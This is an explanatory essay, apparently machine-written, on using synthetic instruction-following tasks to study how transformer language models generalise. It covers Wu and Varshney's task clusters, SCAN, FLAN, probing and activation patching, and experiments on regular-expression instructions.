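# Synthetic instruction-following tasks as a way to study how language models learn and generalise

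## What a synthetic instruction-following task is

A synthetic instruction-following task is a small artificial exercise for studying how a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text, learns to follow written instructions. The experimenter writes every rule behind the data. For example, the instruction might be the string "k k p z", the input the symbol "u" and the correct output "w". The string has no meaning in ordinary language, so a model can learn only from training examples that after "k k p z", "u" calls for "w" and "v" calls for "s", while after "m r r", "u" calls for "t". Wu and Varshney (2025), in *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, give a natural-language counterpart in which the instruction is "given a location, state its continent", the input is "New York City" and the output is "North America".

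Both examples have the same form. Wu and Varshney write it as a sequence [I; x; y], which is an instruction I followed by an input x and an output y. A task is a function f: X → Y from inputs to outputs. The instruction specifies the function, and the correct answer is y = f(x). Several instructions can specify the same task ("which continent is this place in?" would do just as well), but each instruction must specify only one task, or the problem would have no definite answer. A model trained on such sequences learns to predict each token, or unit of text, from the tokens before it. To test the model, the experimenter supplies I and x and checks whether the next prediction is y. Wu and Varshney make the input and the output one token each, with nothing in between, so the experimenter can study how the model forms its answer at a single position in the sequence.

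### Three tests of generalisation

A model can get all its training examples right just by memorising them, so researchers test it on examples that were not in the training data. They can hold back inputs, instruction wordings or whole tasks, and success on one of these is weak evidence of success on the others.

| Absent from training | Test example | What a correct answer takes |
|---|---|---|
| The input | The familiar continent instruction with "Nairobi", a city no training example used | A rule or fact that links the new input to its output |
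| The wording of the instruction | "Which continent is this place in?" with "New York City" | Recognising that new words pick out a known task |
| The task | "Given a location, state its hemisphere" with "New York City" | Working out an unpractised function from the instruction |

The "k k p z" task allows only the wording test, because its pairings are random and a model cannot infer one that training left out. Wu and Varshney therefore show the model every pairing and hold back some of the instructions. They generate the instructions from regular expressions, compact patterns that each describe a set of strings, so a model can recognise a new instruction by its pattern. But the instruction only names a task, so a model that had never learned the mapping could not work it out from the instruction.

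Other instructions spell out a procedure. In the regular expression a\*b, the star means "any number of these, including none", so the pattern matches b, ab and aab but not aba. In *What Makes Instruction Learning Hard?*, Finlayson, Richardson and colleagues (2022) use the pattern as the instruction, and the task is to decide whether a given string matches it. A model that has learned what the symbols mean could in principle apply a pattern it has never seen. All three tests are possible here. A longer string is a new input for a\*b. The pattern b|aa\*b, where the bar means "or", matches the same strings, so it is a new wording of the same task. The pattern (a\*b)\* describes a new task.

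The distinction is less clear in natural language. "Translate this sentence into French" contains no procedure for translating, so a model can follow it only if it already knows some French. Many instructions that look like descriptions therefore work as names for abilities a pretrained model learned in earlier training.

### From SCAN to synthetic instructions

The best-known predecessor of these tasks is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). It is a set of 20,910 commands generated from a small grammar with 13 words. Each command has one correct sequence of actions, so "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one word at a time. When they trained the networks on a random 80 per cent of the commands, the best network got 99.8 per cent of the rest right. They then trained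 networks on the full range of commands for the other verbs, but on "jump" only by itself. The best network got 1.2 per cent of combinations such as "jump twice" right.

Accuracy was 90.3 per cent when the same experiment used "turn left" in place of "jump". Lake and Baroni attribute this to the left-turn action also appearing in the outputs of other training commands, such as "walk left", whereas JUMP appeared only in the output of "jump" itself. Accuracy on new "jump" combinations rose when training included some others, to 38.3 per cent with eight and 88.4 per cent with 32. An experimenter using this one dataset could therefore conclude that these networks generalise almost perfectly or hardly at all, depending on what was left out of training.

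Finlayson and colleagues point out that SCAN also fits the [I; x; y] form in two ways. The whole dataset can be a single task with each command as an input, or each command can be the instruction for its own task, with no input. If "jump twice" is unseen, it is a new input on the first reading and a new task on the second. Control over the data also does not guarantee that a dataset tests what its makers intended. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) found that SCAN does not always capture the kind of generalisation it was built for. Models that did well on it did not necessarily do well on the reverse task of turning actions back into commands.

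Instruction tuning starts with a pretrained model. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took a model with 137 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and trained it further on 62 existing text datasets, writing ten instruction templates for each. They sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by task type, and counted a dataset as unseen only if training had included nothing from any of its clusters. Without worked examples in the prompt, the resulting model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Wei and colleagues also tried replacing the training instructions with bare labels such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]", or removing them. Both versions did substantially worse on the held-out clusters, as one would expect if a label helps only with the task it labels.

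*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) groups T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions with FLAN as early work on instructions and generalisation. By 2022 it was clear that models could learn from natural instructions, but much less clear which properties of the instructions mattered. Finlayson and colleagues built their regular-expression environment to study this question, and to their knowledge it was the first fully synthetic environment for instructions.

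### Why natural instructions hide causes

Wei and colleagues define "unseen" carefully, but their definition covers only instruction tuning, the last stage of FLAN's training. The model had already been trained on 2.49 trillion tokens of web documents, dialogue and Wikipedia. Even if FLAN correctly answers a question from an unseen cluster, some of that earlier text may well have contained the same kind of question.

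Knowledge of the world can also make results hard to interpret. A model that gives the wrong continent may have misinterpreted the instruction or may lack information about where the city is. Knowledge can also produce a right answer from a model that made little use of the instruction, so some researchers give instructions that conflict with what the model has learned. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports tests of an older ChatGPT with counterintuitive rules, such as flipped truth values. One exact-match score fell to 10–20 per cent in most settings, from above 20 and usually above 30 with normal instructions. A second score stayed at 70–80 per cent. Ignoring the rule would have given zero, so the model was making some use of the instructions. Invented wording raised performance more often than it lowered it, perhaps because it reduced the influence of what the model had learned before.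 Removing familiar language can therefore change the behaviour under study as well as clarify it.

Natural instructions for the same task tend to share words, so a model could sort them by those words without understanding them. With synthetic data, the experimenter can break this link by changing one word and pairing the new instruction with a different task. For example, replacing "initial" with "secondary" in "return the initial letter" changes which letter the model should return. Long answers are a more practical problem, because when a reply runs to a paragraph, it is hard to say at which token the model carried out the instruction.

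### Training from scratch, or prompting a trained model

One of the two main ways researchers use synthetic tasks is to train a model on them from scratch. Wu and Varshney do this with a six-layer model, so it has seen only their data. They know which task each example belongs to and can follow the model throughout training, during which its internal vectors came to group by task. Their results show how this kind of network behaves on this kind of data. Model size may also matter. In the FLAN experiments, instruction tuning improved performance on held-out tasks for the largest models but harmed it for those with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

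The alternative is to give simplified prompts to an existing model. In *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, Pola and Balasubramanian (2025) show Meta's pretrained Llama models a short record with the lines "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", and ask for the value of one field. The prompt contains everything needed for the answer. Changing "glyph" to "fruit" in the instruction changes the correct answer and leaves the rest of the prompt the same. The models in this kind of experiment are closer to the ones people use, but their training history is unknown. Pola and Balasubramanian acknowledge that their small datasets and one-word answers do not cover longer contexts, varied formats or questions that need outside knowledge.

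Finlayson and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on synthetic data because earlier work suggested that pretraining helps even on unrelated tasks. For the same reason, their results may not show how a model learns from scratch.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The model splits the text into tokens, which are often smaller than words. For example, one Llama model needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds something to it. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state, and the running sum at that token's position is the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron transforms the information gathered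 at each position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so in a sequence [I; x; y], the hidden states over the instruction I cannot depend on the input x. The hidden state at x can depend on both. If the output y is the next token, any information the model has computed from the instruction must reach the position of x before it can affect the answer.

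### Probes, clusters and patches

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's hidden states. They might collect the states at the input token, label each with its task, and test whether the probe can predict the task for new examples. In the notation of Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), f_l(x) is the model's state at layer l, and the probe is a function g that maps f_l(x) to a property z. Success shows that the information can be extracted from the states, provided that the probe has not simply memorised its training labels. Hewitt and Liang test for memorisation in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) by also training the probe on random labels. One probe identified parts of speech with 97.3 per cent accuracy, but reached 92.8 per cent on the random labels. A linear probe, which is simpler, did about as well on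 the real labels (97.2) and much worse on the random ones (71.2), so its success is better evidence about the model.

A model can contain information that it doesn't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help. A probe on one of these networks could still tell past from present 82.2 per cent of the time, compared with 82.4 per cent for a network trained on mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. In a related comparison, starting with random vectors instead cut the probe's accuracy from 83.7 to 60.1 per cent, where guessing would give 50. This is a good reason to train from scratch when studying what a task itself teaches.

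Clustering needs no trained classifier. An algorithm groups hidden states that lie close together, and the researcher checks whether the groups match the tasks. A match shows that task is a prominent feature of how the hidden states are arranged, but again doesn't show that the model relies on it. If the groups don't match the tasks, the model may still represent the task. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned an easy and a hard feature equally well and classified new cases perfectly by either. The easy feature accounted for over half the variance in the network's internal vectors and the hard one for about 5 per cent, and only the easy feature formed clear clusters in the directions of greatest variance.

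Researchers have to intervene in a model's computation to find out what the model uses. In activation patching, they take two prompts that differ in one respect, such as Pola and Balasubramanian's requests for "fruit" and "glyph". They run the "fruit" prompt and save the hidden state at the word "fruit" in one layer. Then they run the "glyph" prompt, replace the state at "glyph" in the same layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish. If the answer changes from "sigma" to "orange", the saved state was enough to redirect the model. Repeating this layer by layer shows where the replacement has an effect.

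In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) show how far probes and patching can disagree. They had models complete rhyming couplets. In the largest models of three families, a probe at the line break could often predict the upcoming rhyme word. They then patched in the state at that point from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of Gemma-3-27B's completions, but almost never in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which kept relying on the last word of the first line.

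Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Swapping "glyph" for "fruit", for example, cannot locate the components that read a record, because both prompts need them. Patching also supports no claims about prompts unlike those tested. Restoring a state from a working run into a broken one tests whether that state is sufficient, while the reverse tests whether it is necessary. If a backup component can take over, though, breaking the main one may do little visible damage. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) adds that the choice of metric and of altered prompt can change the result.

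Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, trace part of the trouble to interaction, meaning that the measured effect of one component depends on what the rest of the model is doing. They ranked attention heads by importance in two ways, by breaking a working run and by restoring a broken one. For prompts that differed in a single singular or plural word, the two rankings correlated at 0.996. For a name-completion task with less similar prompts, the correlation in one model was 0.15. They explain this difference by showing mathematically that the interaction shrinks as the hidden states from the two prompts get closer. Synthetic tasks help here because researchers can build pairs of prompts that differ in one token but still require different answers.

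## How a small transformer learns to tell which task an instruction names

A model that has learned fifty tasks still has to work out which one an instruction names. Wu and Varshney designed their synthetic data to isolate this step, and they considered two ways a transformer might do it. The hidden states for each task might form a cluster, however the instruction is worded. Or the states might be scattered, and the model might identify the task from them in some less orderly way. The results support clusters but don't show whether the model relies on them. The best evidence on that question comes from other small models.

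### Fifty tasks with arbitrary answers

Each task consists of five input-output pairs, or mappings, which Wu and Varshney draw at random from a vocabulary of 25 symbols. No two tasks share a mapping, but they often share inputs. The fifty tasks have 250 inputs in total, so the average symbol is an input in ten tasks. A symbol such as "u" then has ten different correct outputs, and the model can tell which one applies only from the instruction.

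The instructions come from random regular expressions. A program builds each expression by picking one to three special characters, such as the star, and giving each of them three to ten ordinary symbols to work on. Another program then generates strings that match the expression. A simpler expression, k\*pz, would yield "p z", "k p z" and "k k p z". Each task has one to six expressions, and each expression supplies ten instructions. A second expression for the same task might yield "h d d g". Wu and Varshney call the strings from one expression an instruction distribution.

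They report an average of 152 instruction variants per task, but their settings allow at most 60 distinct instructions per task (six patterns with ten strings each). The training and validation sets together contain 7,615 instances, or 152 per task, so the figure seems to count every combination of an instruction with one of the five mappings. That would make about 30 distinct instructions per task.

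The model has six layers, 23 million parameters and hidden states of 768 numbers each, and it has the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Wu and Varshney tested it on three instructions from each pattern of ten tasks, after training it on other strings from the same patterns. A completely new pattern would not be a fair test, because nothing in the string would connect it to a particular task.

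### Hard examples

If the hidden states form clusters, the simplest explanation is that the model groups instructions by the symbols they share. One way to check this is to give each task several patterns. For example, "k k p z" and "h d d g" can name the same task but have no symbols in common, so a model that relied on shared symbols would keep them apart.

Wu and Varshney also test the opposite case, with what they call hard examples. They take some of the training instructions, change one symbol in each, and assign the altered instructions to a new task with the same inputs but different outputs. For example, if the input "u" calls for the output "w" after the instruction "k k p z", it might call for "y" after "k k p q". These two instructions would fall in the same cluster if grouped by appearance but in different clusters if grouped by task.

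### Scoring clusters against tasks

The input token's position is the one to examine because its hidden state represents only the input at layer 0, and by the last layer the model must be able to produce the output from it. Wu and Varshney collected the hidden states at this position from many instances and grouped them at each layer using k-means. This algorithm places a chosen number of centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until little changes.

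The adjusted Rand index is one of their three measures of how well the clusters match the true tasks. Suppose there are six states, three from task A and three from task B. K-means puts all the A states and one B state in the first cluster, and the other two B states in the second. Of the 15 pairs of states, four share both a task and a cluster, and six share neither. The clusters therefore agree with the tasks on ten pairs, which gives an unadjusted Rand index of 10/15, or 0.67.

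Some of that agreement would arise by chance. Six of the 15 pairs share a task and seven share a cluster. If someone shuffled the cluster labels, 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 pairs would share both on average, and 4.8 would share neither, which makes an expected index of 7.6 / 15 = 0.51. The adjusted index is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement:

ARI = (0.67 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.32

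Perfect clusters score 1 and random ones about 0, so one misplaced state lowers the score a lot in a sample this small. The correction matters more when there are many tasks. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the uncorrected index is often close to 1 even for very different groupings, because most pairs are in different groups in both. Adjusted mutual information applies a similar correction to a measure of how much a state's cluster reveals about its task.

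The third measure, F1, combines precision and recall, and its value depends on how it is applied to clusters. The six states average 0.83 if each cluster counts as a prediction of its most common task, and 0.62 if F1 is calculated over pairs. Wu and Varshney give the general formula but do not say how they applied it, and F1 does not correct for chance, so the two adjusted measures are easier to interpret.

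Two of their choices make high scores more likely. They told k-means the true number of clusters, and they first compressed the states to three dimensions with t-SNE whenever this improved the result. t-SNE is designed to keep neighbouring points together, but it can make weak clusters look strong. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that for any clustered dataset there is another with almost no separation between its clusters and exactly the same possible t-SNE outputs. Scores computed after t-SNE are therefore weak evidence of how far apart the clusters were in the original 768 dimensions. They are still evidence that states from the same task were neighbours in that space, because t-SNE does not use the task labels and would otherwise be unlikely to produce clusters that match them.

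Reducing vectors to a few dimensions can also hide groups. In *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026), a low-dimensional view of pretrained models' instruction vectors did not show the groups clearly, but a linear probe identified the task from the vectors more than 98 per cent of the time.

### Clusters during training

All three scores rose during training and levelled off at high values, and they were generally higher in the upper layers. The scores for layer 0 hardly changed, as expected, since its states contain no information about the instruction. The clusters grouped instructions from different patterns of the same task and mostly separated the hard examples from the originals. In an earlier version of the paper, Wu and Varshney report an F1 above 0.9 late in training on a set that contained both.

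This is good evidence that the model does not group by appearance alone. But it had trained on these few hard examples, so it could have memorised them as exceptions. The result does not show that it would correctly place an unseen one-symbol change. Results on this set also varied more across three random seeds, which the researchers attributed to instability in learning the hard examples.

Within each task's cluster there were smaller ones. States grouped by instruction pattern, and more finely by the combination of pattern and mapping. Part of this structure has a simple possible explanation. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of hidden sources, such as dice with different biases. After enough of the sequence, the hidden state came close to a sum:

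h ≈ μ + θ(task) + ν(token)

Here μ is the average state, θ is an offset for the task and ν is an offset for the current token. If Wu and Varshney's model has the same structure, and the task offsets are larger than the token offsets, its states will form one cluster per task, each containing a smaller cluster for each input. The sum has no term for wording, so the grouping by instruction pattern suggests that the states also contain some information about the wording.

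To study unseen instructions more directly, Wu and Varshney took the state for each test instance and found its ten nearest neighbours among the training states. The share of neighbours from the same task rose sharply during training. They then used the neighbours to predict the output, and these predictions also became highly accurate, improving from layer to layer. This test is stronger evidence of clustering than the k-means scores because it used the original states without t-SNE. However, the researchers calculated these predictions from the states, and the model may produce its own answer in another way.

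The same trends appeared in a much smaller model with 55,000 parameters (hidden size 32) and in one with 202 million (hidden size 2,048). The small model learned slowly and needed 500 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 200 in the main experiment. In another variant, related tasks shared three mappings, and an input could have more than one correct output. States from related tasks formed a joint cluster that contained a tighter cluster for each task. Wu and Varshney also found task clusters in pretrained LLaMA and GPT-J models.

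### The sudden rise in accuracy

For the first few epochs the model got almost no outputs right, and then its accuracy rose abruptly. The training loss, which measures prediction error, had been falling all along. Wu and Varshney hypothesise that the model spends the early epochs learning to identify tasks, as the clusters form, and can learn the outputs only after that. The falling loss is weak support for this, because the model also trains on predicting the instruction's symbols and could reduce its loss by learning the patterns without connecting them to tasks.

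A rival explanation is that the plateau lasts while the model slowly learns where to attend. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list, and saw a similar plateau followed by a jump. While the loss barely moved, the model's attention gradually shifted towards the numbers it needed. Multiplying the attention on the right positions by ten from the start made the model learn sooner, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 prolonged the plateau. Giving a new model the embeddings and attention weights of a trained one largely removed the plateau, but giving it the trained multilayer perceptron instead did not help.

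In Wu and Varshney's model, information about the instruction can reach the input token only through attention. Accuracy may therefore jump once the model learns to attend to the symbols that distinguish one task from another, and the same change may sharpen the clusters. The learning curves are consistent with both this explanation and Wu and Varshney's. Repeating Gopalani and Hu's intervention on instruction data, while tracking both clusters and accuracy, would be a more direct test.

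### Putting the clusters to use

Wu and Varshney reasoned that if a model has to form task clusters anyway, it might learn faster if it formed them before training on the full task. They first trained a model with a hidden size of 256 to predict a task's identity number from the instruction alone, without any inputs or outputs. A special token at the end of the instruction marked where the number should come. Task clusters formed during this pretraining. When the researchers then trained the model on the full task, it learned faster and reached higher accuracy on unseen instructions than a model without pretraining. It also beat a model pretrained only to predict the text of the instructions, so familiarity with the instructions does not account for the whole benefit.

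Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found a similar result with another kind of data. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, they trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. With fewer than about 94 chains, the model learned to recognise which chain it was looking at. With more, it first learned a general method that also worked on new chains. Giving the second layer the chain's true identity during training raised this threshold about tenfold, which the researchers attribute to faster memorisation of the chains. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning (2025)* describes a related remedy for models trained from scratch, whose internal task vectors remained noisy. It uses a training algorithm that encourages such vectors to form.

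These results suggest that identifying the task is a substantial part of what the model has to learn. They provide less evidence about whether the clusters themselves matter. With an identity number, the model doesn't have to infer from the outputs which instruction patterns belong together, and this could help however the model stores that information. A useful control would be to pretrain on wrong numbers, with each number assigned to patterns from unrelated tasks. If the model builds on its clusters, then well-separated but incorrect clusters should slow its learning.

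The second application was changing some tasks without damaging others. Wu and Varshney labelled a few tasks "toxic" and retrained the model to answer their instructions with the outputs of non-toxic tasks. Every method they tried worked on the toxic tasks, but retraining the whole model lowered accuracy on the other tasks by 21 percentage points, and retraining only the output layer lowered it by 12. They then added a second output layer for the toxic tasks and a small switch that chose between the two layers based on the last hidden state. This reduced the drop to about 8 points. The switch needed only one example of each unaffected task, so the task must be easy to read from the hidden state. But the switch is in effect a probe, and the original model had no such component.

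### What correct answers already require

Some separation between tasks is unavoidable in this dataset. If "u" is an input in ten tasks, it has ten different outputs, and a model that gets them all right must have ten distinguishable states for "u" by the last layer. Finding that an accurate model separates its tasks therefore partly repeats the finding that it is accurate. The reported correlation between clustering and accuracy, above 0.6 in the upper layers, adds little because it is calculated across the whole of training, and almost anything that improves during training will correlate with accuracy.

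A more informative result is that the final states for different inputs to the same task are near each other. After "k k p z", "u" and "v" require different outputs, so keeping their states together has no obvious benefit for accuracy. The model could have grouped its final states by output instead, placing "u" in one task near "v" in another whenever both required "w". The high scores for task suggest that it did not mainly group them this way.

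Accurate models don't always separate tasks, either. In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on four kinds of regression problem, in which the model infers a numerical rule from examples. It did well on three of them, yet its hidden states for those three overlapped heavily. When the researchers removed attention heads one at a time, they found that the same heads mattered for all three, which suggests that the model solved them with one shared procedure. Wu and Varshney's random mappings can't be solved with a shared procedure of this kind, so their clusters may be due in large part to using tasks that have nothing in common.

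The test also covers only known tasks. Evidence from Yan and colleagues suggests that a model can handle new tasks through a different process. In their small transformers, the states for unfamiliar tasks lay along directions nearly perpendicular to those that distinguished the familiar ones. We might therefore learn very little about how a model would approach a new task by mapping its clusters for fifty known ones.

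### Moving a state from one cluster to another

A model may represent a task clearly without using that representation to produce its answer. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, gave pretrained Gemma models prompts made of worked examples. A linear probe could identify the task from the hidden states at tokens throughout the prompt. But when they copied hidden states into a prompt without examples, only the states from a few tokens, such as the colon just before an answer, reliably made the model perform the task.

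To find out whether Wu and Varshney's model uses its clusters, a researcher would have to move a state from one cluster to another and check whether the answer changes to match. The researcher could take two tasks, A and B, that both accept the input "u", and average the states for each task over its other inputs. The difference between the two averages is a shift from A's cluster to B's, which the researcher adds to the state for "u" under an instruction for A. If the model uses the cluster to identify the task, the output should change to B's answer for "u". That answer played no part in calculating the shift. Copying in the whole state from another prompt would be a worse test, because in the upper layers the state at the input token already contains the answer, which would be copied along with the task. Neither a shift between two instruction patterns for the same task nor a random shift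 of the same length should change the output. The researcher would need to repeat the test at every layer, because at some point the model will have finished combining task and input.

Wu and Varshney report no intervention of this kind, but Han and colleagues carried out a similar one. Their 12-layer model had to predict numbers from examples that followed one of four hidden rules, each using a different four of the 16 input values. Partway through training, the states for one rule had formed their own cluster, while those for the other three rules still shared one. The researchers replaced the states in layer 5 with the average state for a different rule. Swaps within the shared cluster had no effect or slightly reduced the error, while swaps between clusters raised it sharply. By the end of training, each rule had its own cluster, and every swap to another rule raised the error significantly.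 At both stages, swaps raised the error only when they crossed clusters, which is hard to explain if the model doesn't use the clusters.

A larger error shows that the swap disrupted the model, though not that the model went on to apply the other rule. Gibson and colleagues provide evidence for that as well. When their model recognises a Markov chain, its first layer joins each symbol to the one before it and encodes the pair. The second attention layer averages these codes over the sequence, and the last multilayer perceptron combines the average with the current symbol to make a prediction:

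φ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ), prediction = ψ(sₙ, φ)

The average φ is the model's record of the task, and its values for different chains formed increasingly distinct clusters during training. The researchers gave the model a sequence from chain A but replaced its average with one from a chain B sequence, leaving the information about the current symbol unchanged. The model then predicted the next symbol using B's probabilities.

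Instructions from a regular expression also have characteristic pairs of neighbouring symbols, so a model could recognise them in a similar way. Hard examples would make this more difficult, because changing one symbol in a long instruction alters at most two pairs, and the model would have to give those two more weight than all the rest combined.

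## Which properties make an instruction hard to carry out

A model can recognise an instruction and still fail to carry it out. Finlayson and colleagues can study this failure because each of their instructions is a regular expression that the model has to apply to a string of a's and b's, answering "True" if the whole string matches and "False" if it does not. None of the test expressions appears in training, so the model has to work out what each one means from its parts. Wu and Varshney cannot study this failure with their tasks, because their instructions only name mappings that the model has memorised.

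### How to run a regular expression

These expressions use three operators: the star, the bar (called union), and concatenation, which puts one piece after another. The expression a\*b therefore has two operators, a star and a concatenation.

A program can check a string by turning the expression into a finite automaton, a machine that is in one state at a time and moves to the next according to the letter it reads. The smallest automaton for a\*b has three states:

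| State | If the next letter is a | If the next letter is b | Does a string that ends here match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (no b yet) | Stay | Go to Match | No |
| Match (one b, at the end) | Go to Fail | Go to Fail | Yes |
| Fail | Stay | Stay | No |

For the string aab, the automaton stays in Start for both a's and moves to Match at the b. For aba, it moves from Start to Match at the b and then to Fail at the last a. Finlayson and colleagues count how many different states a string visits, which is two for aab and three for aba, and call this number its execution states.

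They also record whether the set of matching strings is star-free, meaning that some expression can describe it using union, concatenation and "not", but no star. A star-free set may also have an expression that uses a star. For example, a\* is star-free because it matches any string that does not contain b. So is (ab)\*, which matches strings that don't start with b, don't end with a, and contain neither aa nor bb. The standard example of a set that is not star-free, which *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) also uses, is (aa)\*. It matches strings of an even number of a's, and checking that requires keeping track of whether the count so far is odd or even.

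### A thousand expressions and a strict score

Finlayson and colleagues' Exploration RegSet has a training set of 1,000 expressions with 20 strings each. The expressions have up to six operators and the strings up to 15 letters. No two expressions match the same set of strings, so each of the 500 test expressions describes a task not seen in training. The test set has about 200 strings per expression, half of which match it.

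The pretrained model is ByT5-Large, which has 1.2 billion parameters and reads text one character at a time. GPT-3, given examples in the prompt but no further training, did no better than guessing.

After fine-tuning, ByT5 averaged 97.1 per cent accuracy across the 500 test expressions. The researchers' main score is the share of expressions on which the model gets at least 90 per cent of strings right. ByT5 scored 89.6 per cent on this measure, missing the threshold on 52 expressions. The main score is stricter than the average because, in the average, high accuracy on some expressions can make up for accuracy no better than guessing (50 per cent) on others. The model got every string right for only 69.9 per cent of expressions, although the rules are exact and the data contain no errors.

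### Which expressions the model failed to learn

The table gives the percentage of expressions that the model learned to at least 90 per cent accuracy.

| Property | Easier group | Harder group |
|---|---|---|
| Counting in cycles | Not needed (star-free): 91.9 | Needed: 71.9 |
| Matching strings of up to 14 letters | 64 or fewer: 95.1 | More than 64: 57.5 |
| Operators | Five or fewer: 95.2 | Six: 80.3 |
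| Sub-expressions | All seen in training: 95.9 | At least one unseen: 87.5 |

(For five or fewer operators, Finlayson and colleagues also give a figure of 92.9.)

The number of matching strings had the biggest effect on difficulty. By this measure, a\*b has a size of 14, while (a|b)\*b, which matches anything that ends in b, has a size of 16,383. The median size in the training set was 8. Finlayson and colleagues suspect that a model can handle small sets with simple shortcuts, which stop working as the share of matching strings approaches half. But size can't be the whole explanation, since the last letter alone decides whether a string matches (a|b)\*b.

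The harder groups are also small. The percentages imply that the model learned 41 of the 57 expressions that need counting and 42 of the 73 that match large sets of strings. These groups probably overlap, because an expression usually needs several operators to match many strings. The researchers report no comparison that separates the two effects.

Accuracy also fell as the number of execution states rose. When an automaton can be in many states, the right response to the next letter depends on more of what came before. A related measure, ambiguity, did not predict difficulty well. It counts how many parts of the expression a letter could belong to as the string is read. In `a|ab|abb`, for example, the first `a` in a string could belong to any of the three alternatives.

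### A difference that disappeared

When Finlayson and colleagues compared expressions with the same number of operators, the model learned those containing an unseen sub-expression about as often as the others. A sub-expression is a piece that an operator acts on, such as a|b in (a|b)\*. Without controlling for the number of operators, the model learned fewer of the expressions that contained an unseen sub-expression. Lake and Baroni's networks, by contrast, could follow "jump" but failed on new combinations of it.

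To see how this can happen, suppose a model learns 95 per cent of short expressions and 80 per cent of long ones, whether or not they contain a new piece. There are 100 of each, and 20 of the short ones and 80 of the long ones contain a new piece. The model will then learn 83 per cent of the expressions with a new piece and 92 per cent of the others, a nine-point gap due entirely to length.

Researchers can easily make this correction with regular expressions because each one has an exact number of operators, but there is no agreed way to count the operators in an English instruction. However, the result may not extend far beyond this environment, which has only two letters and three operators. Training may have covered the possible combinations well enough for a new one to cause little difficulty.

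### Hard RegSet

Finlayson and colleagues then built a harder dataset of the same size, Hard RegSet. Every expression in it requires counting in cycles and matches more than 64 strings, and every test string visits more than four states. They trained and tested the model on each dataset in all four combinations:

| Trained on | Tested on | Average accuracy (%) | Learned to at least 90% accuracy (%) | Learned perfectly (%) |
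|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Exploration | 97.1 | 89.6 | 69.9 |
| Hard | Hard | 88.9 | 65.6 | 15.2 |
| Exploration | Hard | 77.2 | 23.4 | 2.0 |
| Hard | Exploration | 66.8 | 11.0 | 3.8 |

Some of the difficulty came from too little training on hard expressions. Only 14 per cent of the Exploration training expressions require counting in cycles, and training on hard expressions instead of the Exploration set raised the score on Hard RegSet from 23.4 to 65.6 per cent. The remaining gap between 65.6 and 89.6 per cent is better evidence that the properties themselves matter, because each score comes from testing a model on the same kind of data it was trained on.

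The 11.0 per cent is perhaps the most surprising result. Both datasets use the same letters and operators, so a model that had learned what the operators mean should have done better on the ordinary expressions. The actual model seems to have learned methods that work mainly for the kind of expression and string it was trained on.

### Counting and long histories

Finlayson and colleagues suggest that natural instructions will also be harder when they involve counting in cycles, allow many interpretations, combine many steps, or require the model to keep track of a long history. They did not test these conjectures in natural language.

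Later mathematical work supports the finding about counting. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Yang, Chiang and Angluin that transformers with "hard" attention recognise exactly the star-free sets if they can attend only to earlier positions. Hard attention is a simplification in which each attention head picks out a single position. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (2026) proves that transformers with ordinary "soft" attention are also limited to star-free sets if they receive no separate information about each token's position. In the experiments in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025), a trained transformer reached at most 52.1 per cent on parity, which means deciding whether a symbol occurs an even number of times.

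These proofs cover strings of any length, so they don't rule out success on strings of 15 letters, and ByT5 did learn most of the expressions that need counting. They also apply only to models that answer immediately. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that a hard-attention model needs intermediate steps for tasks like parity, and that the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to the length of the string. ByT5 had to answer without such steps, but newer models can write "odd" or "even" after each letter.

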